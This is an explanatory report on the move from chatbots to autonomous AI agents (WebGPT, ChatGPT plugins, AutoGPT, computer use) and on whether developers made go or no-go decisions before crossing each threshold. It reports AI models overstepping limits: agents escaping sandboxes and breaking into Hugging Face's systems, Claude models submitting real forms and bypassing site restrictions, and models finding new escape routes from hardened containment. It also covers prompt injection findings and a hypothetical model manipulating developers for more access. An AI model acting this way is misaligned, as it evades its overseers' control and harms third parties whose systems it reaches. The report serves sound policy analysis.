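# Candidate thresholds between chatbots and autonomous AI agents, and why they were crossed without a go or no-go decision

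## What are the candidate thresholds, and what counts as a go or no-go decision?

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces more text. In a chatbot, a person types a question, the model generates an answer, and the person decides what to do with it. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Between 2021 and 2026, developers moved from building chatbots to building agents. They connected models to the web, gave them places to run code, let them act in many steps and use people's accounts and payment methods, left them working for hours or days, and allowed them to edit the software that runs them.

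Each of these changes was a candidate threshold, meaning a new way of acting or a new degree of independence where someone could have drawn an explicit line. A go or no-go decision is a recorded choice about whether to cross such a line, made beforehand, on stated evidence, by someone with the power to refuse.

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents by their independence, as systems that accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic defines them by control, as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Researchers apply the same word to a system that calls one tool, a system that pursues a long objective and a system that adapts over time. A product can therefore cross several thresholds while its label stays the same.

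### How a chatbot becomes an agent

A model alone can only output text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. When the model outputs a tool call, which is a request to use a particular tool, the scaffold carries it out.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer. The example task is to add an architecture diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project to its readers. It goes through the loop as follows:

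1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. This contains a list of tools (one of them runs typed commands on the computer), a description of which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, instructions on when to ask permission, and the user's request.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which returns some reasoning and a tool call: a command that prints the contents of the README.
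3. The scaffold runs the command and appends both the call and the file's text to the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt to the model. The next output can draw on what the file contains, and may be another tool call, for instance one that writes the diagram into the file.
5. Eventually the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call, reporting that the diagram is in place. The loop stops and the user can reply.

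In Bolin's example, the user complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with the whole history in the prompt.

The loop has no fixed length. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, and when a conversation exceeds the model's input limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version so that work can continue. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep running code from affecting anything outside it. The user can change the sandbox settings or the approval rules midway, and Codex adds a message with the new permissions and continues. The sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex, so tools that the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A person can therefore considerably expand what an agent can do by editing a settings file, without changing the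 model.

### Capability and affordance

Capability is what a model can do if given the means. An affordance is a means of acting that people give it, such as network access, a login or a payment card. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from the London organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between two kinds of capability. A system's "absolute capabilities" are everything it could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. Its "contextual capabilities" are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. For example, a model may have learned how to browse the web, but browsing is not a contextual capability until someone gives it an internet connection. Connecting it expands its contextual capabilities without changing its absolute capabilities.

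Sharkey and colleagues add a category of "reachable capabilities", which includes whatever a system could do with further affordances it can obtain from its present position. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web to find an online calculator. By this reasoning, internet access provides more than the ability to read pages, because it leads to other tools. They also suggest, as a hypothetical, that a very capable system with only a terminal might manipulate its developers into granting it more access.

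*Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), rates what an agent can do and what it may do on two separate five-level scales. The capability rating only sets an upper limit on permission, so an agent can be treated like an employee who could do a job alone but still needs approval first. The worked example is a data-engineering agent in use at the company, whose permission is deliberately set below its rated capability. The right level of permission depends heavily on whether people can reverse a mistake. A team can undo a coding agent's change to a repository that keeps old versions, but it cannot take back a command to an industrial chemical process.

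The EU's code of practice also makes this distinction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, model providers following the code should consider affordances, including the degree of human oversight, as a source of risk alongside capabilities.

Capability and affordance can change at different times, which makes it harder to say when a threshold mattered. Sharkey and colleagues observed that the models of the time were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolds that let them act as autonomous agents, but thought slightly better models might. If so, an affordance that looked harmless when people granted it could become consequential after a model upgrade, even though nobody had granted anything new.

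### The seven candidate thresholds

| Candidate threshold | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Internet access | Current information, and contact with text and systems that strangers control |
| Code execution | Any operation the computer permits, beyond a fixed menu of tools |
| Unsupervised multi-step action | A chain of actions with no person approving each one |
| Acting in people's accounts | A real person's identity, private data and permissions |
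| Spending money | Financial commitments to other parties |
| Long unattended runs | Hours or days in which errors can build up before anyone looks |
| Self-modifying scaffolds | Changes to the tools, memory and instructions that govern later actions |

Internet access, code execution, accounts and money are affordances. Unsupervised action and long runs are degrees of independence. Self-modification is both, because the scaffold an agent would modify contains its tools and the rules about when to ask a human.

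Crossing one threshold can mean crossing another. An agent that can run code on a networked machine may be able to reach the internet even if its tool list has no browser, and an agent in a logged-in shopping account may find a saved card there. Each threshold can also be crossed partially. The tool list in Bolin's example includes a web search tool with live web access switched off, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as internet access.

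Independence is especially hard to define by a single threshold. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure it by what remains for the user to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and argue that developers can choose this level separately from the agent's capability. To show how, they vary only the user's role and keep the same model, tools, computer and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

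- Level 1, operator: the user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request and offers code completions.
- Level 2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might leave the reading to the agent and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and executes, asking the user which literature deserves more attention. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over.
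- Level 4, approver: the agent contacts the user only about obstacles and consequential actions, for example to get a password or confirm the format of the report.
- Level 5, observer: the agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and has an emergency off-switch, with no other way to intervene.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they say depends partly on the tools available. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. They worry that approval at level 4 could become rubber-stamping, and they propose certificates that would cap the level at which an agent may operate. Zheng and colleagues find the account of human roles clear but object that it includes no procedure for weighing the consequences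 of choosing one level over another.

A single product can span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed 30 prominent agents on this scale, using public information and correspondence with developers rather than experiments. Chat assistants generally fell between levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business users often configure a workflow agent at level 1 or 2 and then deploy it at levels 3 to 5, where an incoming email can trigger it with nobody present. One chat product ranged from plain question answering at level 1 to autonomous web actions at level 4 in one interface. Staufer and colleagues warn that its users may not anticipate which requests will trigger real-world actions. In such a product, the developer makes the higher level available and the user's request determines whether the agent reaches it.

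### Lines that people had already named

Some of these lines were in public discussion by early 2023. Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME that April, set out a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI. Tegmark, an MIT researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, presented it as a summary of conventional past wisdom about avoiding an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI designs ever better AI. It has four items:

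- Don't teach it to code, because this makes it easier for AI to improve itself repeatedly.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API, an interface through which outside programmers can use the model in their own software, because malicious actors could build it into their code.
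- Don't start an arms race, because that rewards speed over safety.

Tegmark's verdict was that industry had already violated all four. The essay blames commercial and geopolitical pressure more than bad intentions.

Tegmark's list shows that people could conceive of these lines at the time, but it is weaker evidence that anyone had drawn them. Tegmark gives no source for the individual rules, names no company that had adopted them, and published them as already broken. His list also only partly matches the seven thresholds. Both include internet access, but his list has teaching a model to code, which builds a capability, while the seven include code execution, which is an affordance that lets the model run code. A public API appears only on Tegmark's list, but it may have mattered as much as any of the seven, because outsiders who can call a model from their own programs can write scaffolds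 for it, and the original developer is then no longer the only one choosing its tools.

Sharkey and colleagues came closer to the thresholds in the table. They suggested that an advanced agent might have to request human permission before accessing the internet, using financial resources, creating new instances or running code. Such permission would cover one action by an agent that already exists. They also recommended more broadly that any proposal to change a system's affordances go through an audit, which would take place before the agent had the means to act.

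### What counts as a go or no-go decision

The term is already in use for AI. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a risk management framework from the US standards agency, a go/no-go decision concerns whether to design, develop or deploy an AI system. NIST describes the framework's actions as neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps, which leaves organisations a good deal of room over what would count as a "no". A stricter test has five conditions:

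1. Someone names the line before anyone reaches it. Otherwise people can place it, afterwards, wherever the product happened to stop.
2. Someone specifies what evidence would justify crossing.
3. A particular person or body has the authority to refuse.
4. Someone records the outcome, including the reasons.
5. Crossing without approval has consequences.

Rocket launches illustrate the last condition. In May 2023 SpaceX asked to change the communications plan attached to one of its launch licences, adding a new control room and dropping a poll held two hours before launch to check readiness. On June 18 it used the unapproved room and skipped the poll. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, later proposed $350,000 in civil penalties, half for each alleged violation. The FAA could pursue the alleged breach of procedure whether or not the launch failed.

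The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets a rule about autonomy itself. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environment or targets can require a new review. The rule thus specifies which weapons need approval and who can refuse it. It also covers changes after approval, which are the difficulty with AI agents because developers keep revising their tools and settings.

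The rule may nevertheless have had little practical effect. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that officials can waive the review, for instance in cases of urgent military need. It also cites a Defense Department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Developers may have avoided weapons that would require it, the threshold may have been so high that no weapon came near it, or the exemptions may have been generous. A written threshold is therefore not enough on its own, and it also matters whether anyone has ever had to stop at it.

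Requiring all five conditions would exclude most decisions that companies make about their own products, since outside penalties are rare. Asking which conditions a given step met is more informative. ExxonMobil's procedure, for example, can end in refusal even with no regulator involved. Under the procedure, reviewers must lower an agent's permitted autonomy until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at the lowest level, they must not deploy the application in its current form.

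A decision about how to launch differs from a go or no-go decision because it assumes the launch will happen. It settles who gets access first, what warnings they see and which actions trigger an approval prompt. These choices can reduce harm substantially, and a staged release can contain real go or no-go decisions if someone can halt it between stages. The useful evidence of such a decision is a statement, made beforehand, of what result would stop the release. The scope of the decision also matters. A company may test a model against a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own policy requires extra safeguards or a halt, and approve it on good evidence. If the company gives the same model a payment card six months later, the earlier approval covers this new affordance only if the reviewers had considered it.

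## How did language models get the internet and a place to run code?

Early large language models were trained on much of the internet but could not access it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned largely from web pages and learned nothing further once training ended. When people asked it about obscure facts, it often made up an answer. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and read pages before it answered. On a single day in March 2023, the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to browse the web, run code and connect to outside services.

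### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues) describes a text-only browser for a language model. The scaffold gives the model a written summary with the question, the visible part of the current page, the passages it has quoted, its past actions and the number of actions left. The model replies with one command from a short list. It can search the web with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, find text within a page, quote a passage, go back or stop. The scaffold carries out the command and writes a new summary. In one example, the question is how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The model has searched, opened a page on a bird site, quoted a passage and returned to the results, with 96 actions left.

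The scaffold ignores any output that is not on the list but still counts it as an action. The summary is the model's only record of earlier steps. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit, it writes an answer from the passages it has collected.

To train the model, the team gathered about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons in which people judged two answers to the same question. They used the comparisons to build a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people will prefer. They used its scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they adjusted the browsing model to make it more likely to repeat whatever had led to a high score. In rejection sampling, the model attempted a question many times and they kept the answer with the highest score. The best version made 64 attempts at each question. People preferred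 its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

The model had live access to the web during both training and use, and Nakano and colleagues included a short section on the risks. In their example, if the browser had let the model fill in forms, the model could have edited a Wikipedia article and then cited its own edit as a reliable-looking reference. Even without a human demonstration, if the model had found this trick by chance, reinforcement learning would probably have strengthened it, because the reward model scored answers along with their references.

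Nakano and colleagues thought WebGPT posed very little danger. Its browser allowed only Bing queries and links that already existed, so the model could not directly edit anything. They noted that a sufficiently capable system might find a way around such limits, citing the science-fiction novel *Crystal Society*, but judged WebGPT far too weak to do so.

OpenAI's WebGPT researchers proposed that as models become more capable, the burden of proof that web access is safe should rise, "even at train time". They suggested tripwire tests as one way to catch exploitative behaviour early. These tests give a model an opportunity to misbehave and set off an alarm if the model takes it. When it announced WebGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that even following links can have side effects, and said it was working on internal safeguards against risks that would grow with capability.

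The principle was reasonable, but neither document gave a procedure for applying it. Nakano and colleagues did not say how capable a model would have to be before the standard rose, what would count as proof, or who would judge it, so any later team could have believed it was following the principle.

### The dispute over boxing

Researchers worried about AI had long discussed "boxing", or isolating an advanced AI so that it can answer questions but cannot otherwise affect the world. WebGPT prompted an online argument among them about whether OpenAI had abandoned the idea. One participant replied that there was nothing to box yet, because OpenAI did not have a system with general human-level abilities. Another concluded that the organisations likely to build such a system do not practise boxing, so plans that rely on it are irrelevant.

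Jacob Hilton, one of the four people who led WebGPT, addressed the objection in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He argued that as AI improves, it needs less access to the outside world to cause harm. Restrictions therefore have to be severe to make it much safer, and severe restrictions hinder research in ways that are hard to justify. He also argued that working with web access early would let researchers discover risks while the stakes were low and build the habit of evaluating them. He thought developers should think carefully before crossing one "bright line", which was training models on tasks that require real-world side effects.

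The main critic agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was not dangerous in itself, but objected to the direction of research. In the critic's view, WebGPT was roughly reinforcement learning on the internet, a setting that rewards a model for acting independently and where its actions can have permanent effects. The critic expected other developers to copy it. The critic also rejected Hilton's claim that only severe restrictions help, because even a partial restriction makes it harder for a model to learn how the outside world works and how to manipulate people. The critic argued that researchers who wanted to discover risky behaviour early should use strong safeguards and announce that this kind of work would soon have to stop.

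A defender of the project, who had discussed these risks with the team early on, thought that withholding internet access was a poor way to make AI safer. It makes a model much less useful, which tempts developers to compensate by building a smarter one, and the defender considered that more dangerous. The defender also argued that an AI clever enough to do serious harm with a browser could probably do it without one, for example through its developers' internal systems. People who trusted isolation might rely on it to contain a dangerous model, and then a single leak would be catastrophic. The defender thought it would be useful if a successor to WebGPT visibly cheated, because people would learn from the example while it did almost no harm.

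The two also tried to put numbers on the risk. The defender suggested that the case would look very different if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. The critic thought 1% was a more sensible starting point because the project occupied an estimated 4–5% of the company's research staff. The defender answered that the direct risk came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and releasing them to the public, but accepted a higher figure if indirect effects were counted, such as helping OpenAI raise money. They agreed that this particular model was unlikely to do damage, but disagreed about how much its example would influence others and whether a norm against web access would help.

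Two facts weaken the charge that WebGPT opened the internet to language models. The best version did not use reinforcement learning, which the team tried with live web access but left out of the models in the main evaluation because it added little to rejection sampling. And as another participant pointed out, Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model with access to a search engine about six months earlier. Facebook's system was more limited: one component wrote a query, a search engine returned some documents, and the system used them in its reply. WebGPT could read the results, choose a link, search again and decide when it had enough. Facebook therefore reached the threshold first if it is defined as access to current web content, but its system did not meet the stricter definition of a model choosing its own path through the web.

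The defender also recalled that, before the project went ahead, the team had wondered whether the risks were significant. The defender told them that the case against worrying was overwhelming, and believed that the research would probably not have happened if the arguments for worrying had been more convincing. This is one person's recollection, offered while defending the work, but it suggests that people did consider whether to proceed and could have decided not to.

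### ChatGPT plugins

The same questions arose for a consumer product on March 23, 2023, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced tools that ChatGPT could call during a conversation. OpenAI ran two of them, a web browser and a code interpreter, and published the code for a third that searches a user's documents. Twelve other organisations supplied the first third-party plugins, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier, which lets an event in one online service trigger an action in another.

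OpenAI limited the browser to GET requests, which ask a site for the contents of an address, as when a person opens a web page. Submitting a form usually sends a POST request, which carries data for the site to act on, such as a comment, an order or an edit to an article. A browser restricted to GET can read an encyclopaedia but should not be able to change it. OpenAI said the restriction excluded "transactional" operations such as submitting forms, which pose more safety and security problems.

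OpenAI acknowledged that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. Under web standards, a GET request should not change anything important, but website owners do not always follow this rule. A participant in the WebGPT argument had pointed out that on some sites, following a link can log a user out, delete a file or get someone banned. Browsers once fetched links in advance to save time, but their makers cut back partly because of such accidents. OpenAI also ran the browser separately from the rest of its infrastructure, made it follow websites' instructions to automated visitors and limited how many requests it sent.

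The code interpreter let the model write and run Python programs in a sandbox with temporary disk space. A user could upload a spreadsheet and ask for an analysis. The model would write a program, run it, and build on the result with further programs until the conversation ended or the session timed out. A firewall kept this code off the internet. OpenAI mainly wanted to prevent the model's code from having unintended effects in the real world. It conceded that the lack of internet access made the sandbox less useful, but called this "the right initial tradeoff". The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI already expected to revisit the limit.

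Third-party plugins could act outside ChatGPT from the start. A developer wrote a file describing what a service did and how to call it. The user chose which plugins to switch on, the scaffold put their descriptions into the model's prompt, and the model decided when to call them. OpenAI described this as a "safety-first" way to connect its models to the outside world.

The next day, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had cut its code sandbox off from the internet so that generated code would have no direct effects in the world, yet was offering ChatGPT more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps through Zapier. Someone replied that some Zapier actions must come close to running code, and guessed there was a 40% chance that a user would set up a connection within a couple of weeks. Another asked what plugins made possible that outside programmers could not already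 do through OpenAI's API.

With open network access, a program in the sandbox could contact any address and send anything. A plugin is more restricted, because it offers only operations that a developer has described in advance, the service behind it can check and refuse requests, and the user has to switch it on. This difference matters less when tens of thousands of operations are available, and an email sent through an approved service still affects whoever receives it. The limits on the browser and the sandbox applied only to those two tools, so with a suitable plugin the same model could do things in the same conversation that neither tool allowed. Developers could already make such connections through the API, and plugins made them available to people who could not write the software themselves.

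OpenAI knew of several ways this could go wrong. Its red teams, made up of staff and outsiders who try to make a system misbehave, found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, in which text planted in a page, file or message makes an agent follow someone else's instructions. They also found that plugins could send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information sent to them.

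OpenAI used these findings to design safeguards and to justify a gradual release. Access began with a small group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers and developers from a waitlist. OpenAI planned to expand access as it learned more about real use, and to offer plugins to programmers building on the API after this trial period. As reasons for going ahead, OpenAI said that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT launched, that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas, and that access to current information could reduce fabricated answers.

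OpenAI did not say what finding would have stopped the expansion. Its announcement cites WebGPT as a motivation for the browser and lists Hilton among the contributors, but does not mention the rising burden of proof. The browser still followed WebGPT in restricting what the model could send.

### How the two limits loosened

The rule against submitting forms no longer held once developers built agents that use web pages as a person would. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that clicked, typed and filled in forms in a remote browser. Such a product cannot be limited to GET requests, because booking a table means sending data to the restaurant's site. OpenAI relied on other controls, including asking the user to confirm before consequential actions. These controls depend on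 the model recognising which actions are consequential, whereas the GET limit applied regardless of the model's judgment.

The limit on code lasted longer in OpenAI's products. OpenAI launched Codex, a cloud-based coding agent, in May 2025 with internet access switched off while the agent worked on a task. In June it let users switch access on so that the agent could install software packages and run tests that needed outside resources, but it kept access off by default. Users who enabled access could restrict the agent to particular websites. They could also restrict it to GET and similar requests for reading data, a rule that had applied to every user of the 2023 browser.

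OpenAI warned Codex users that internet access brought risks of prompt injection and of leaking code or passwords. It allowed access because modern software is built largely from packages that other people publish online, and an agent that cannot download them may be unable to run the program it has been asked to fix.

In 2023 OpenAI decided to keep generated code offline for all its users, but after June 2025 the new setting let each user decide for their own projects. Users usually knew more than OpenAI about what the agent could damage in those projects, but less about how the model behaved. A user who enabled internet access for one model might also leave it on when a stronger model replaced that one. Under the WebGPT principle, the change of model would have required a fresh justification, because the burden of proof was supposed to rise with the model's capability.

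### The return to offline training

Developers revisited the question of access during training in the autumn of 2026, after several failures. OpenAI later reported that in July its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI strengthened its defences, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported on September 26 that agents had escaped a sandbox again the previous weekend.

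Anthropic's problem was closer to the one Nakano and colleagues had imagined. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude models had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in use within the company. In response, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the cutoff will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

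On October 23 OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) linked the decision to the series of incidents. The models now use a stored version of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). They can still practise searching and reading, but a mistaken click or a submitted form reaches no real website. The drawback is that a stored copy lacks current information and the unpredictability of the real web.

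This is close to what Nakano and colleagues recommended in the 2021 WebGPT paper. As models became more capable, the developers could no longer show that live access was safe, so they withdrew it. But Nakano and colleagues wanted the standard of proof to rise before the danger did, while the companies acted after their models had affected other people's systems.

The new rules also covered only part of the access that models had gained. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* concerns research settings, which the company distinguishes from those in which customers use its released models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. A sensible argument for training a model offline before connecting it is that a half-trained model is less predictable, and training can reinforce a harmful trick before anyone notices. The critic of WebGPT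 had similarly argued that the worst problems were likely to arise during training. But a finished model still encounters planted instructions and real forms when customers use it, so offline training cannot by itself establish that the model is safe to connect.

The events of 2026 gave some support to each side of the old argument. Live web access during testing led to unwanted actions on real sites, as the critic had feared. But the Hugging Face incident began in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, which fits both the defender's warning about relying on containment and Hilton's claim that more capable systems need less access to do harm. When OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new containment, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to keep programs isolated), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate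 between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI could look for these weaknesses before resuming training only because it had models capable of finding them.

### Were these go or no-go decisions?

The first condition is that someone names the line in advance, and people did. The WebGPT team identified web access as a risk that would grow, and singled out form submission as the dangerous part. Hilton named training on tasks with real-world side effects as a bright line. OpenAI kept its 2023 browser from submitting forms and its 2023 sandbox from running code with network access, and explained both choices publicly. People at the company therefore knew where the lines were well before its products crossed them.

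These steps fall short on the condition about evidence. The WebGPT team gave grounds for believing that GPT-3 was harmless with a limited browser, but set no standard for the next model. In 2023 OpenAI had detailed findings from its red teams but had not stated what result would have halted the release. When it opened the Codex sandbox to the network, it explained what users could do with the access and how they could restrict it. A safety case would also have had to explain why the risk that justified keeping code offline in 2023 had become acceptable, or why the new controls were enough.

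OpenAI had the authority to refuse internet access or code execution in each of its own cases. Its public accounts do not name a person or committee that weighed the decision. The one exception is a recollection that the WebGPT team sought advice and might have dropped the project. Once network access became a setting, users could also refuse it by leaving it off, but they could not see the company's internal tests.

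OpenAI explained why each design was acceptable in a research paper and in product announcements. It published these explanations with the finished systems, and readers cannot tell from them whether anyone argued for waiting. The WebGPT principle was only a recommendation in a paper, so a developer that ignored it faced no penalty.

Developers came closest to a no-go decision in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI stopped training and rebuilt its containment before resuming, which must have been expensive, and Anthropic made the return of live access depend on control over its agents. This is roughly the burden of proof that Nakano and colleagues intended. It will be hard to meet, because a developer that wants to reconnect its models has to show that its controls would hold against systems that have already found new ways out.

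## When did AI systems begin to take many steps without approval?

BabyAGI and AutoGPT appeared in late March 2023, about a week after OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins. These programs, written by two people outside the AI laboratories, let GPT-4 work towards a goal in many steps. Plugins had a waitlist, but anyone with paid access to OpenAI's API could run BabyAGI and AutoGPT immediately. WebGPT had already taken long series of steps without approval in 2021, but only inside a research project.

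### BabyAGI and AutoGPT

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI. According to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wanted to automate the whole company. The prototype turned out to work better as a general agent for carrying out tasks. Nakajima cut it down to 105 lines of code and posted it on GitHub, a site for sharing software, as Fast Company Middle East reported. The program runs a loop:

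1. It takes the first task from a list.
2. It asks the model to carry out the task, supplying the overall objective and relevant earlier results.
3. It stores the answer in a database that serves as memory.
4. It asks the model for new tasks in light of the answer, and puts the list in a new order.
5. It returns to the first step.

Nothing in the loop makes it stop, but Nakajima's first version only produced text because it did not execute the model's answers. Within weeks, developers he did not know had written versions that acted on the internet. In the terms that Feng and colleagues later used, Nakajima's original had high autonomy and low agency, and the later versions added agency.

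Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small company, released AutoGPT on March 30. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The model then divided the work into smaller tasks and chose among tools for browsing, handling files and running code.

By default, AutoGPT paused after each action. According to its README, the user could then approve one command, approve a chosen number of commands in advance, give feedback or exit. Users could also remove the approvals by adding one word to the command that started the program, which put it in "continuous mode". The user guide calls this mode "potentially dangerous" and advises against it because the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise. The developers had therefore identified the threshold, and they left each user to decide whether to cross it.

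The agents performed badly. *GAIA* (2023), a test by Mialon and colleagues, contains 466 questions that people find simple but that take several steps to answer. One asks how many patients a US government website lists as enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne. A person needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer. The questions are divided into three levels, which take roughly up to five steps, five to ten steps, and any number of steps.

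| Share of questions answered correctly | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person selected | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

At Level 2, where a loop should help, AutoGPT answered one of 245 questions correctly and did worse than the same model without a loop. It was also slower than people on the easiest questions, averaging 7.6 minutes to their 6.8. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 partly explained its poor performance. Users also found that it repeated completed tasks, and OpenAI charged them for every step. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk. He added that "their development merits careful assessment" because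 the programs were a step towards systems acting on their own across the internet.

No institution was responsible for making that assessment. BabyAGI and AutoGPT were ordinary software that their developers could publish without asking anyone, and they used a model that OpenAI already sold. OpenAI could have cut off a user's access afterwards. A commenter on the thread *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster* thought this made such agents safer than ones built on freely downloadable models, because one company could shut them down. But by then another user had already set up an agent called ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying humanity. To make the decision beforehand, OpenAI would have had to consider what scaffolds outsiders might write for GPT-4 before offering the model through an API.

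The poor results made the loops look harmless, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the experiments as a chance to find problems while the damage would be small. In December 2023, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which examined whether such agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. Better models then made the loops more capable, as Sharkey and colleagues had anticipated they could. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best combination of model and scaffold correctly answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions. These are a subset of the full test, so the comparison with AutoGPT is rough, but the improvement is far too large to be explained by the difference in questions.

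### The computer use release

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer through its screen. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model works out how many pixels to move the cursor and returns an instruction to click or type. The scaffold carries this out and sends a new screenshot. Earlier agents needed a purpose-built tool for each kind of action. With computer use, an agent could in principle use any program on the machine, including a browser and any accounts the user was logged in to.

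Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. For safety reasons, the company did not allow internet access during training, so the training did not cross Hilton's "bright line". The model generalized to other software faster than the researchers expected, but it was still unreliable. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model of this kind and 70–75% for most people. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, the model accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

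Anthropic checked the release against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models that pose greater catastrophic risks. It found that the model, even with computer use, remained at AI Safety Level 2 and so needed no additional safeguards. It argued that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply the skills it already has, rather than fundamentally increasing them. It also argued that later models might need Level 3 or 4 safeguards, and that computer use could make their risks worse. Anthropic therefore judged it "likely better to introduce computer use now", so that it could start dealing with safety problems before the stakes were too high.

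The first argument is roughly the distinction between capability and affordance. It makes sense for knowledge of dangerous biology, which a model either has or lacks whether or not it can move a cursor. It is less reassuring about other harms, because an agent that misunderstands a request can delete a file rather than just give a bad answer, as a chatbot would. Anthropic recognised this and said its main concerns were present-day harms, particularly prompt injection, which could reach the model through a screenshot. But it did not state how reliable the model had to be against these harms. It used monitoring, added measures to discourage misuse around the coming US elections, and told developers to take precautions.

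The argument about timing explains why a developer might start early, but not when it should stop. Once one model can use a computer, customers will expect the same from its successors, and the question of whether to introduce the skill doesn't come up again. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating its safety measures but did not say what result would lead it to withdraw the feature.

AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* records that the US and UK AI safety institutes tested the model before its release and that METR assessed it independently. This work covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The evaluators reported results but did not say whether the model was safe or appropriate to release.

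Measured against the five conditions for a go or no-go decision, the release does better than the web and code tools of 2023:

| Condition | Computer use, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| A line named beforehand | Partly met: the policy had defined levels of catastrophic risk, but no line for operating a computer |
| Evidence specified | Partly met: the policy required an assessment of catastrophic risk, but Anthropic gave no pass mark for prompt injection or mistakes |
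| Authority to refuse | Partly met: Anthropic could have held the model back, but its announcement names no person or body that made the choice |
| Outcome recorded with reasons | Met: Anthropic published its finding and its argument for releasing now |
| Consequences for crossing without approval | Not met: the policy was the company's own, and no outside body had to approve |

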